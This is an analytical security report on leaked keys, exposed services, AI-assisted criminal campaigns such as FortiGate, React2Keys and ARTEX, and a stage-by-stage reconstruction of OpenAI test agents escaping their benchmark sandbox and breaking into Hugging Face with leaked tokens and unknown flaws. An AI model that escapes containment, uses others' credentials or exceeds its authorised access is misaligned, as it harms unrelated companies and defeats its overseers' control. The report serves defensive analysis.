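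### What one key opens

The number of working keys doesn't measure how much they expose, since a key may open an abandoned hobby project or an entire company. Demir and colleagues checked which repositories their 119 GitHub tokens could access. Together the tokens opened 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private, and the holder could have changed the code in all 9,720. One token reached 3,496 repositories, while others reached none. The average is 82 repositories per token, but it is a poor guide to what a typical token opens because a single token supplies up to 36% of the total.

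Beyond access to code, 13 tokens gave administrator rights over whole organizations, and 20 could be used to publish software packages, which other people's programs may then install automatically. One token gave administrator access to the files that define a company's entire infrastructure and its payment services.

The most serious cases on websites involved institutions that one would expect to be careful. At a bank that regulators consider critical to the global financial system, an exposed AWS key gave top-level access to several cloud services, including those that hold the bank's other secrets and its encryption keys. An attacker with such a key could reach many other systems without exploiting a software flaw. The bank promptly removed its exposed keys from the site, but the study doesn't report whether it revoked them. A national energy provider exposed credentials on an administration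 portal for its systems, and a supplier to one country's banking network exposed a token that gave access to the software that country's major banks use. Neither replied to the researchers, though both revoked the credentials.

Spending across cloud accounts is similarly skewed. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* reports that 88% of 10,616 leaked AWS keys still worked when the company retested them in August 2026. Among the 1,059 accounts whose previous month's spending the company could read, the median was three cents. The lower-spending half spent less than $20 combined, out of a total of $420,631, while nine accounts spent more than $10,000 each. Spending is only a rough guide to what an attacker could do with an account, but one that spends three cents a month probably isn't running a business's main systems.

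Of the roughly 9,300 working keys, 768 (about 8%) gave full control of a company's account, and 130 controlled the central account from which an organization manages all its others. The company behind these figures also reports that 84% of the ordinary user accounts whose rights it could read were administrators. That figure overstates the share among leaked keys in general, because accounts with fewer rights often can't look up their own rights and are therefore missing from the sample.

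Some keys that pass a validity test can't do much. Amazon had already detected and restricted 12% of the working keys that belonged to ordinary user accounts, though those keys could still be used to log in. In the Hugging Face scan, only 907 of the 3,343 AWS keys could list the account's storage.

Most databases in the Hugging Face scan were tiny. The median size for MongoDB, the most common type, was 2.8 megabytes, and many of the names suggested tutorials. The largest database held 618 gigabytes, about 18% of all the data behind the 8,594 working database logins. Another held 393 gigabytes of identity-check records, including government document numbers. Truffle Security's *Millions of India KYC Records Exposed by a Leaked Database Key* traces the password for that database to a small 2019 GitHub project with no stars or forks, which dataset builders had collected along with everything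 else.

The company's first account of this database estimated that it covered 3.7% of the world's population. That estimate is based on the 300 million identities that the owner says its whole platform has verified, and Truffle Security says it did not confirm that they are all in this database. The largest collection in the database had 16.1 million records, about a twentieth of 300 million, which is still a very large exposure for one password in an obscure project.

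Because some keys give far more access than others, the number of keys an attacker checks matters a great deal. Someone who tries 12 of the 119 GitHub tokens at random has about a one-in-ten chance of trying the one that opens 3,496 repositories. An agent's persistence would therefore be an advantage. The scans show which keys are exposed, but none used an attacking agent, so they don't measure how many of those keys an agent would find.

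If defenders revoked half of the 119 tokens at random, there would be an even chance that the one reaching the most repositories still worked. Revoking that token alone could remove more than a third of the repositories within reach. Owners and issuers therefore gain more by first identifying which leaked keys have administrator rights than by revoking keys in the order they found them. Because access is so uneven, small samples are also unreliable. Two researchers who each tested an agent with 20 leaked keys could get very different results just because one sample included a key to a company's central account.

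## Exposed services and intrusions by people using AI agents

Attackers can get into some systems without a leaked key. Owners put servers that run AI models, servers that connect agents to outside tools, databases, and firewall management pages on the public internet, sometimes with an easily guessed password or none at all. These exposed services are the other main part of ambient exposure. Since early 2026, security companies and government agencies have described real intrusions in which people used AI, and some of their reports explain how the attackers got in.

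### What internet-wide scans count

Researchers count exposed services by trying to connect to every IPv4 address, the older type of internet address that is still widely used, and recording which ones reply. Both researchers and attackers can run these scans because there are only about 4.3 billion possible IPv4 addresses. Many replies include the program's name, and some include its version, so researchers can sort the results by product and sometimes by version.

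A reply to a scan proves only that something is there. A firewall's management page probably shouldn't be public, but a stranger still can't get in if it has a strong password and requires a second proof of identity. The service may also be a decoy. A scan in May 2026 could have counted CyberDesserts' AI server as exposed, although its purpose was to attract attackers. Researchers would often have to try logging in to learn which services would admit them, and that is illegal in many countries without the owner's permission. Criminals try anyway, so they can learn more than researchers about which services let strangers in.

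Counts also depend heavily on the period they cover. ARTEX is an open-source program in which a team of AI agents tries to break into systems. Its developer released it in July 2026 for authorized security tests, but criminals soon adopted it. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) cites researchers who had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles open to the internet by early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a news summary of a later warning, gives a count of 8,427. This count covers all consoles seen between June 1 and November 24, so it probably includes some that had already disappeared and may count some twice because they changed address. Some consoles belong to researchers and authorized testers.

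Much of the evidence about attackers who use AI agents comes from servers the attackers themselves left exposed. Amazon's researchers found one attacker's plans and tools on a server that anyone could read, and Google's researchers found another attacker's control server open to the internet. Evidence from these servers is unusually detailed, but it overrepresents careless attackers, who are probably less skilled than the rest. The published cases may therefore exaggerate how much AI-assisted intrusions depend on easy targets.

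### Six hundred firewalls with weak passwords

Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker, or possibly a small group, got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These firewalls control traffic between an organization's network and the internet, and can also let employees connect from outside. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that the attacker looked for management pages open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords. Amazon's researchers did not see the attacker exploit a flaw in the firewalls.

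Each of these logins required a public management page, a weak password, and no second login step, so correcting any one of these faults would have prevented it. There were fewer victims than firewalls because some organizations had several. AWS does not report how many firewalls the attacker tried and failed to access, so the share that were open to this method is unknown.

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, one to write most of the tools and attack plans and another for advice when stuck inside a particular network. Once, the attacker submitted the complete layout of a victim's network, including working credentials, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach more systems. AWS thinks that working on this scale would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team.

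A person still ran the standard attack tools and decided what to do with the results, so by the definition used here, much of the AI's role was chatbot help rather than the work of an agent. The case therefore shows how much a weak attacker with AI advice depended on exposure. An agent acting on its own might do better or worse.

Poorly protected passwords also helped the attacker after the initial break-in. The firewalls' saved settings contained passwords in a recoverable form, and the attacker used these to enter the networks behind the firewalls. In several organizations, the attacker then stole the complete database of employees' login credentials. At least one victim's most powerful administrator account had a password that was either weak or the same as one stored on the firewall.

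The attacker mostly failed against better-protected systems. AWS found notes recording that the owners had patched the targeted services or closed the connections the attack needed, and that some flaws did not apply to the victim's software. The attacker wrote that one victim's important systems were "well-protected". After such failures, the attacker usually moved on to another target.

This is as close as any of these criminal cases comes to comparing one attacker's results with and without exposure. The notes record attempts that failed, so lack of skill was clearly part of the reason the attacker moved on. Moving on alone wouldn't prove that, since an attacker has little reason to persist while easier targets remain. AWS adds that the attacker could not fix a failed exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) or improvise when conditions differed from the AI's plan.

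That weakness may not last. Anthropic scored people who used AI for cyber operations by how dangerous their activities were. The share it rated medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56% in under a year, between the first and second halves of the study period. The growth was concentrated among people using AI for some of the most harmful work, such as lateral movement and stealing credentials from systems they had already entered.

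### Thousands of credentials in six hours

In the second quarter of 2026, a criminal used AI agents to scan organizations for weaknesses and collect credentials, according to CyberInsider's (2026) account of a report by Google's threat researchers. The attacker first broke into one organization's cloud servers, then combined an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and a set of written instructions for agents. The agents targeted other organizations, correcting errors and switching between internet addresses without needing continuous human direction.

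The operation, including building the system, took less than six hours and compromised thousands of credentials belonging to third parties. Riley (2026) explains in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* that the traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's own addresses. The person mainly contributed the initial break-in and the instructions. Google's researchers considered the agents' speed and independence significant, but not the techniques, which already existed.

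It is hard to say how much this attack depended on exposure. CyberInsider doesn't explain how the attacker entered the first organization's cloud. The agents scanned for vulnerabilities, and John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, calls the attack a "mass exploitation campaign" in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). Those descriptions suggest software flaws, probably known ones. But people in this field often use "vulnerability" and "exploitation" for misconfigurations too, so the case shouldn't count as evidence for either side.

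The number of credentials is also a poor measure of the damage. If they were like the leaked AWS keys that Truffle Security studied, most gave access to little of value, and a few may have mattered a great deal.

An attacker with thousands of keys still has to find those few, and agents have begun to help with this too. CyberInsider reports that Google found an agent platform on the exposed control server, and that the platform later included a dashboard for organizing and testing more than 23,800 stolen secrets.

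Reports disagree somewhat on how independent such attacks had become. According to Riley, Google had not seen a fully autonomous attack on a real target. CyberInsider reports more narrowly that Google had not seen attackers run a system that both discovered and exploited unknown flaws by itself. The narrower version is easier to reconcile with Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026), which says that Sysdig, a cloud security company, had identified a ransomware campaign called JADEPUFFER as the first that a language model ran from start to finish.

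Google's September statement is no longer current. In November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said attackers were increasingly deploying autonomous teams of agents and, in its subtitle, that this activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

### A year-old flaw on 19,000 servers

The React2Keys campaign, which the security company CloudSEK investigated and named, depended on a software flaw from the start. According to CloudSEK's *React2Keys*, an attacker stole more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 victims through React2Shell, a known flaw in software that many websites use. The flaw lets a stranger run programs on a server without logging in.

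ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026) adds that the main run lasted from November 9 to 19, 2026. The 19,000 "victims" were individual servers, which CloudSEK linked to at least 400 organizations. The attacker took fewer than three secrets per server on average, including keys for cloud and AI services, databases and cryptocurrency.

The owners had plenty of warning. The flaw has the highest possible severity score, and in December 2025 CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers were using. Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that attackers began exploiting it within days of its disclosure. Eleven months later, thousands of servers were still unpatched.

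The campaign reached roughly 1,700 servers a day, over a hundred times the daily number of firewalls in the Amazon case. Better AI could explain the difference, but so could the type of weakness exploited. A password works only where someone has chosen it, but a flaw like this one gives access to every unpatched server running the affected software. An ordinary script can also exploit such a flaw on a large scale, and no one has measured how much the AI added.

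AI seems to have helped the attacker after the break-ins. AIAIAI.FYI's *React2Keys campaign stole 50,000+ credentials...* (2026) reports that the attacker used AI services to test the stolen keys. *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation* (Arghire, 2026) also describes the attacker validating and stockpiling valuable credentials. CloudSEK's investigators got into the attacker's systems and recovered a log of 1.9 million lines, which is strong evidence that the thefts happened. However, CloudSEK sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in calling the campaign "AI-powered".

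Patching would have kept the attacker out of these owners' servers. Storing fewer keys on each server and giving each key fewer rights would have reduced what the attacker gained. Closing exposed services would not have helped much, because a public website has to be reachable. Revoking previously leaked keys would not have helped much either, because the attacker took the keys directly from the servers.

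Once the attacker was in, patching alone could not lock it out. The stolen keys still worked, and the attacker had added its own login key to servers. Owners who only installed the update would have left that access in place, much like people who delete a leaked key without revoking it.

*An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the victims also bore most of the operation's cost, and CloudSEK reports that the attacker used stolen resources for further attacks. How much an agent can attack depends partly on its budget, so a leaked key to an AI service can let it attack more even if the key doesn't give access to any valuable system.

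### ARTEX and the flaws in companies' own software

Intrusions with ARTEX are hard to classify under either exposure or known flaws. The FBI reports that various attackers have used the program since at least August 2026, and that some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. A person describes the goal in ordinary language, and the agents carry out the steps. According to ThreatRoundup, people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

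Attackers using ARTEX stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another case, they compromised customers of a cloud backup service and gained access to more than 2,250 further customer accounts. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that ARTEX was reportedly also used in an intrusion at the European Commission in October.

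The FBI lists fifteen ways in which these attackers got in. Six of them involve credentials, missing password checks or too much trust between organizations:

- stolen or leaked login details
- administrator passwords in the public code of websites
- weak administrator passwords
- a supplier's stolen credentials
- web services that did not ask for a login
- links between the cloud accounts of partner organizations.

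Another seven are software flaws, such as a program treating a visitor's input as an instruction. The remaining two could be flaws or bad settings. This sorting is rough, and the FBI doesn't report how often attackers used each method, so these counts don't show what share of intrusions needed a flaw.

Many of these flaws were probably in software that the victims had written or commissioned. The FBI finds that ARTEX is especially good at attacking neglected systems, such as supplier portals, employee applications, and old services that someone forgot to switch off. A flaw in a company's supplier portal may have no public notice and no outside vendor to patch it. Such a flaw counts as unknown under this report's definitions, but it is often a familiar kind of mistake that any competent tester would look for.

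This makes exposure harder to separate from skill. A company could revoke its leaked keys, correct its settings and install every available patch, and still have such flaws in its own applications. Finding them used to take a skilled person's time, so attackers had little reason to examine an obscure portal. An agent can find them without exceptional skill if it is cheap enough to run on every application a company has.

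The models behind ARTEX are often not the best available. According to the FBI, attackers mostly use inexpensive Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. These models are capable enough, and they appear to comply readily when a user describes an attack as a security test. Keeping the strongest models away from criminals would have done little to prevent these attacks.

The program kept spreading after its developer took it down on October 8. Of the 8,427 exposed consoles in the longer count, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after that date.

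On December 5 the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) extended the warning to other such programs ("super intelligence" is the bureau's term for AI). The FBI says the attackers quickly combine several minor misconfigurations to gain administrative control, so it advises owners to start with the exposures that lead to critical systems instead of fixing problems in order of severity. For example, a readable settings file may look harmless but contain the password for a backup server. The FBI also wants systems to revoke compromised credentials automatically, with staff reviewing the action afterwards, because people respond too slowly.

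Ordinary defenses have had some success against these agents. In one of the FBI's examples, security software on a victim's machines blocked attempts to move to the servers that control all the organization's accounts. ARTEX also produces a lot of suspicious traffic, which may trigger alerts, but the attack may be over before anyone can respond.

### Could good practice have stopped these attacks?

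On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defense agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin reports that the NCSC found none of the weaknesses involved were new and that established security practice could have prevented "nearly everything" it had observed. The agency also warned that attackers using AI can find in minutes a forgotten key or unprotected service that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

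This is the judgement of an agency that helps victims and has no product to sell, so it deserves considerable weight. It is easy to read too much into it, however. Good security practice includes patching as well as removing exposure, so the NCSC's "nearly everything" covers known flaws along with leaked keys and bad settings. The campaigns differ in which of these measures would have kept the attackers out:

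| Campaign | Main way in | Would removing leaked keys and bad settings have prevented entry? | Would patching known flaws have prevented entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate firewalls, January–February 2026 | Public management pages with weak passwords | Yes | No |
| Google's six-hour case, spring 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| React2Keys, November 2026 | A known flaw | No | Yes |
| ARTEX intrusions, since August 2026 | Credentials, missing login checks and software flaws | In some cases | In some cases |

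The NCSC's claim that the weaknesses are not new probably also refers to kinds of weakness, so it can be true even when an agent finds a flaw that nobody had noticed in a particular company's portal. The company can prevent such an attack, but only by testing its own software thoroughly, which is much harder than changing a password.

The agency said that the attack programs give a typical attacker no new capability, but also that they provide "an uplift in capability". These statements seem to conflict, but they probably mean that attackers use the same methods as before and can now apply them faster, more thoroughly and more cheaply. Even if the method used against each victim is familiar, the number of victims rises sharply because attackers no longer need to be selective. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) similarly found that most of the AI-enabled activity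 it observed in the first half of the year added to existing methods instead of replacing them.

Both judgements cover only attacks that somebody noticed. The NCSC describes current attack programs as noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warns that future ones may be stealthier. An attacker who uses an unknown flaw and moves quietly is less likely to appear in the agency's evidence, which could make good practice look more effective than it is, by an unknown amount.

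Some attackers use AI to develop attacks on previously unknown flaws. Riley writes that Google's May 2026 report documented the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working exploit for such a flaw. Google also described groups linked to China and North Korea that used AI to help discover and exploit flaws. These cases show that the NCSC was right to say "nearly", but not that such attacks are common. The largest AI-assisted campaigns described here succeeded with no known use of previously undiscovered flaws.

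A judgement based on attacks between September and November 2026, many of which used cheap models, could quickly become outdated if attackers get access to better ones. In December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for every organization.

AI is also increasing the number of known flaws, even when defenders use it. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), NCSC head Richard Horne notes that major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in a month. Recorded Future found that the number of flaws in the main US database in June 2026 was 43% above the average for the previous six months.

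Each patch protects the owners who install it, but attackers can also learn from it where to look on systems that don't have it. As AI finds more flaws, owners who patch quickly will become safer, and slow ones will become easier to attack, even for attackers who discover no flaws of their own. The servers in the React2Keys campaign had gone eleven months without a patch for a flaw with the highest possible severity score.

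## OpenAI's test agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 is better documented than any of the criminal campaigns, because OpenAI, whose agents carried it out, and Hugging Face have both published reconstructions. No person chose the target or directed the steps, so the skill involved was the agents' own. The reconstructions are detailed enough to identify what made each stage possible.

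According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether agents can exploit software flaws, without the safeguards it adds to its products. The agents used two models: an internal research model, which did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and did not intend to release it. In several test runs, agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks and tried to take them.

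Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack by autonomous agents, but Hugging Face did not know whose they were. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents four days later, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. It published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. The two companies mostly worked from different logs, so their agreement on the main events is good evidence. Their work was not entirely separate, however, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's account, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

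### The stages and their causes

The agents escaped their test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in a package server, which supplied their software. The table classifies that stage and the later ones. The last column gives a judgement on whether the agents would have failed at each stage without a secret, assuming they had completed the earlier stages. Neither company tested this, so these judgements are inferences from the record.

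| Stage | What the agents used | Cause | Would it have failed without a secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the test environment, July 8–9 | Flaws in a package server | Unknown flaws | No |
| Setting up a base outside, July 9 | A third party's application that required no login | Exposed service | No |
| Storing files outside, July 9–13 | An account at another service | Leaked secret | Yes, but the agents had other places to store files |
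| Publishing on Hugging Face, July 10–11 | User tokens from a public dataset | Leaked secrets | Yes, unless the agents could have opened an account |
| Entering Hugging Face's production systems, July 11 | Flaws in its data processing | Unknown flaws | No |
| Taking over a whole machine, July 11 | Access rights of a compromised program | Credentials found inside, with broad rights | Probably |
| Reaching other clusters, July 11–12 | A secret for the tool that manages access to them | Secret found inside | Probably |
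| Taking source code and private data, July 12–13 | Keys for the internal network, code and storage | Secrets found inside | Mostly |

Publicly leaked secrets were the main cause of only two stages, and the agents probably had a substitute in both. Secrets found inside Hugging Face mattered much more, but they were useful only after the agents had got in through flaws that nobody else is known to have found.

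### Leaked tokens, a leaked account and an open application

A Hugging Face user token lets a program act on the site as the user who created it. OpenAI's agents had begun using other people's tokens two months before the intrusion. On May 13, an agent that needed a missing file used a publicly exposed token to look for it. On May 26, agents found six more and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this activity to the July intrusion, but the activity suggests that these agents had begun to routinely try other people's tokens when they were stuck.

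On July 10, an agent found 14 working tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face, one of thousands of datasets there that contain live keys. It confirmed that the tokens' accounts could publish on the site and passed the tokens to other agents. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to prevent this because it both hosted the dataset and issued the tokens. It could have revoked them itself, as it already does for its Enterprise customers.

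The tokens gave the agents the rights of 14 ordinary users, which did not include access to the production systems that run Hugging Face's live site. The agents could use these rights to publish a dataset, which they needed to do because the flaws were in the software that processes datasets. But anyone can open a Hugging Face account and publish a dataset. Without the tokens, an agent would have needed an email address and would have had to complete sign-up. OpenAI describes no attempt to do this, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Agents that could find new flaws in two companies' systems would probably have managed it, though perhaps not quickly.

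The timing also suggests that getting the tokens was the easier part. The agents had them by 09:41 UTC on July 10 but did not upload the dataset that first exposed Hugging Face's internal secrets until about 19 hours later, at 04:35 on July 11. The first secrets came back within three minutes of the upload.

The leaked credentials were for a user's account on a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Agents found them on July 9 and were using them 45 minutes later. For the next four days, the agents stored attack files and stolen credentials in the account. Revoking the leaked credentials would have cut off access to this storage, but the agents also put files in public Hugging Face repositories and on other public sites. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had affected anything at Organization 1 beyond this account.

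The application without a login ran on Modal, a company that rents out computing power. A Modal customer had built it to run code that people submitted and had left it open to "anyone on the internet", as Modal's technology chief Akshat Bubna told Reuters in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). The agents used it as their base for attacking Hugging Face. The service was clearly exposed, but the agents still took almost twelve hours to get from first running code there, at 08:30 on July 9, to full interactive control of their part of it, at 20:16.

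Early news reports that the agents had hacked Modal itself were wrong. Forlini notes that Hugging Face amended its account to say that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised. She also reports that, by OpenAI's count, its models broke into four accounts at four services. Leaked credentials therefore extended the incident to people unconnected to Hugging Face or the benchmark, even though the credentials may not have been essential to the main attack.

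### The flaws in Hugging Face's data processing

When someone publishes a dataset on Hugging Face, programs the company calls workers open it so that the site can display its contents. The agents found two main ways to abuse this process. The first gave them a worker's secrets and source code, and the second let them run their own programs on that worker, according to the company's summary, which is reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

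These count as unknown flaws because Hugging Face had not found them and no patch existed. Revoking every leaked token would not have fixed them. Yet at least one was of a familiar kind, in which a program treats a stranger's text as an instruction. ARTEX also exploits this kind of flaw, and a good human tester might have found this one too. The agents had to find it in an unfamiliar system without being told where to look, and get past the obstacles to using it.

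The first of the two flaws shows how closely skill and secrets were connected. It gave the agents a worker's live production credentials but did not let them run anything on the worker. They had shared the credentials with other agents by 05:04 on July 11. They did not control any production machine until 16:07, eleven hours later, when they ran their first command on a worker.

Agents could also pass on discoveries, as they could secrets. After the research model's agents had worked out how to run programs on a worker, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol did the same on another worker. Another GPT-5.6 agent read ten protected rows of a dataset using a production credential that others had shared. Neither result shows what GPT-5.6 could have done alone. Making the first discovery takes skill, but much less capable agents can then use it.

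Willison, a software developer who followed the case closely, called the attack "very sophisticated". Schneier, a well-known writer on security, called it "really impressive cyberoffense work" in *Detailed Timeline of OpenAI's Cyberattack on Hugging Face* (2026). Willison also noted that the maker of the package server had credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws in it, though the agents may not have used all eight in the intrusion.

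### From one worker to several clusters

The agents eventually ran programs on 41 production workers. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together). They made most of that progress by using credentials. Within five hours of the first command, they had a key to Hugging Face's private code, another to its internal network, and a working token for its staff messaging system.

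One especially useful secret belonged to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, and a compromised worker's account could read it. With the secret, an agent could list about 54 destinations and inspect one cluster with an administrator's view, but this access was read-only. Early on July 12, other agents gained the power to make changes and started their own programs in two connected clusters.

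Hugging Face had not published these secrets, so they were not leaked in the usual sense, and its running systems needed some of them. But a program that opens strangers' files probably did not need access to a secret for managing other clusters. If it didn't, that access was a misconfiguration, and Hugging Face could have corrected it without knowing about either flaw in its data processing.

The agents could also make new credentials. Some services accept any token with a valid digital signature, so anyone who has the signing key can forge one. The agents used signing material from Hugging Face's production systems to forge a token and downloaded a private 731-megabyte file related to the benchmark. Revoking individual tokens doesn't stop this because the attacker can make another, so the owner has to replace the key.

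OpenAI had the same problem with its own systems. On July 19, agents using a different internal model found a signing key and related material that earlier agents had stolen and left on the package server, readable by anyone with access to it. The new agents had played no part in the theft, but the key still worked, so they used it to make themselves administrators again. The same day, agents used credentials from a compromised machine to read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud store. They also took control of a server by adapting a public exploit for a recently published flaw in its operating system, which is the clearest use of a known flaw in the whole record. OpenAI says that none of these actions contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion.

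### A stolen credential that opened very little

The GPT-5.6 agent that got its own code running on a worker also obtained temporary credentials for the machine hosting that worker. Hugging Face's systems accepted the credentials, and the agent could read information about the machine and the worker. The system refused its requests for a wider list of what was running in the cluster and for the cluster's stored secrets, because the credentials' permissions were too narrow.

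The agent had already exploited an unknown flaw, but narrow permissions limited what it gained, without anyone having to detect the attack or revoke anything. These permissions also seem to have mattered more than the credentials' short lifetime, since the agent tried the credentials while they still worked. Agents that share a new secret within half an hour can do a lot before a credential lasting several hours expires.

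The refusals would have contained the attack only if every credential within the agents' reach had had similarly narrow permissions. The research model's agents entered other workers through the same flaw and found credentials with broader rights. They may have succeeded because those workers held better credentials, because the research model was more capable, or because it kept looking after a refusal. The record doesn't show which of these reasons mattered.

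Tight permissions inside Hugging Face would probably have protected the other clusters, the source code and the internal network, but they could not have fully protected the datasets that workers processed, because the workers had to read them. Another GPT-5.6 agent used a worker's credential to retrieve some rows from a private dataset, so the agents might still have got some of the data they wanted.

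### Thousands of failed attempts

Hugging Face counted 17,613 actions in the animated replay it published with its timeline, and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. Most of them "failed" and "went nowhere", according to the company's statements in Forlini's article. The true number was higher, because Hugging Face worked mainly from logs it recovered from the agents' outside base and missed much of what they did elsewhere.

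The recorded actions span about 108 hours, an average of 163 an hour. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day:

| Date | Recorded actions | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, July 9 | 3,779 | 21% |
| Friday, July 10 | 1,135 | 6% |
| Saturday, July 11 | 7,677 | 44% |
| Sunday, July 12 | 3,892 | 22% |
| Monday, July 13 | 1,130 | 6% |

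The agents found the 14 tokens on one of their two least active days. They were most active on the day they entered production and began collecting internal secrets, so the attack still took effort even with the secrets. The agents had to work out what each secret gave access to, and each new system gave them more to try.

Failed attempts do little to set these agents back, and an attacker that can keep trying can be dangerous even if it mostly fails. If each attempt independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.999^n, which is about 10% for 100 attempts and over 99% for 6,280. Real attempts aren't independent, and no number of them would open a system that had no weakness. OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to take part in the Hugging Face attack when they had harder tasks or more computing power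 for reasoning.

All this activity should have made the agents easier to notice, and Hugging Face's automated monitoring eventually flagged the intrusion. But the defenders also had many failed attempts to sort through. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying that the successful path was "hidden inside the noise" of the failed ones. Two thirds of the recorded actions fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that somebody could have reacted sooner.

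With the same access but a different goal, the agents could have done much more damage. Hugging Face says the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the benchmark. Adrien Carreira, one of its engineers, told Forlini that whenever the agents sent a destructive request to the company's cloud, they asked it to simulate the action rather than carry it out.

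### Hardened systems or familiar mistakes?

OpenAI concludes that agents can now work together to "successfully attack hardened production environments". There is good evidence that agents can attack production environments, since they found several unknown flaws and used them against a real company's live systems with nobody guiding them. OpenAI is right that companies should stop assuming, as they usually have, that a long attack needs people to direct it.

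The word "hardened" is harder to defend. OpenAI doesn't define it, and Hugging Face's systems don't meet the definition used here, which requires an owner to have revoked leaked secrets and corrected misconfigurations. A public dataset on Hugging Face's own site contained live Hugging Face tokens, and at least one worker could read a secret that could be used to reach other clusters. After the attack, the company added stricter controls on what may run in its clusters. But its monitoring worked, its internal network was protected, and neither account suggests that it was unusually careless. "Ordinary" would be a better word, and it makes the result more relevant to most companies, because their systems are ordinary too.

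In the post that called the techniques mundane, the SANS Internet Storm Center wrote that exposed service credentials "did the heavy lifting" once the agents could run code. It recommended familiar remedies such as narrower permissions and credentials that expire quickly. It also advised readers to treat OpenAI's first statement as marketing until someone corroborated it. That was sensible in July, when little else was public, but Hugging Face's reconstruction and the package server's published fixes have since confirmed the statement's main points.

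SANS's claim about credentials holds up well against the later evidence if its condition is kept. The agents relied mostly on credentials once they could run code on Hugging Face's workers, but they did not get that ability through credentials. The word "exposed" can also mislead, because the credentials that mattered most were inside Hugging Face, where an outsider could not have found them.

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) argues that almost everything OpenAI presents as a capability was "a joint property" of the model and its environment. He mainly criticizes OpenAI's test environment, where the agents shared a service that had internet access. In his view, OpenAI should not have been surprised by the outcome, because the model was trained to find flaws and its environment was poorly isolated.

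Horatau is right that the environment was part of the cause, as it is in any break-in, but that doesn't make the model's contribution small. A less capable agent in the same environment might have found the shared service but been unable to exploit it. His argument is stronger as a criticism of OpenAI's precautions than as an account of what happened at Hugging Face, where the agents had to find new flaws in a system that OpenAI had not designed.

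Both companies also have reasons to emphasize the agents' capability. Doing so makes OpenAI's models look powerful and makes a failure of containment or defense seem harder to avoid. Security engineers are inclined to emphasize neglected basics instead, since that confirms advice they have given for years. But the two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. OpenAI warns in its report that agents combine flaws, credentials and permissions, and says that narrow permissions and strong authentication are as vital as ever.

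How new the agents' capability was remains in dispute. Settling this would require giving skilled people the same systems, the same leaked tokens and a similar amount of time, which nobody has done. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* shifted attention to why the agents had attacked at all, attributing the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. That explanation addresses the agents' propensity to attack but doesn't resolve the dispute about their capability.

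### Did the agents "log in"?

KESQ's *The AI agents never broke in. They logged in* (2026), a syndicated article about this incident on a California television station's website, adapts its headline from a security industry slogan that modern attackers don't break in, they log in.

The slogan fits several stages. The agents logged in to the account at Organization 1 and used the leaked tokens to act as ordinary Hugging Face users. Later they used stolen keys to enter the internal network and copy private source code.

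The agents did break in, exploiting software flaws to get out of OpenAI's test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems. None of the 14 user tokens could have given them access to those systems on its own, because each token carried only its owner's permissions. If Hugging Face's data processing had had no flaws, the agents could still have read or changed what belonged to those 14 users, which would have been a real but much smaller incident.

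The order of events also matters for preventing a repeat. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, and replaced the stolen credentials. If it had only replaced the credentials, another agent could have opened an account, published a dataset, and used the same flaws to steal the new ones.

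## Claude models that reached real companies during evaluations

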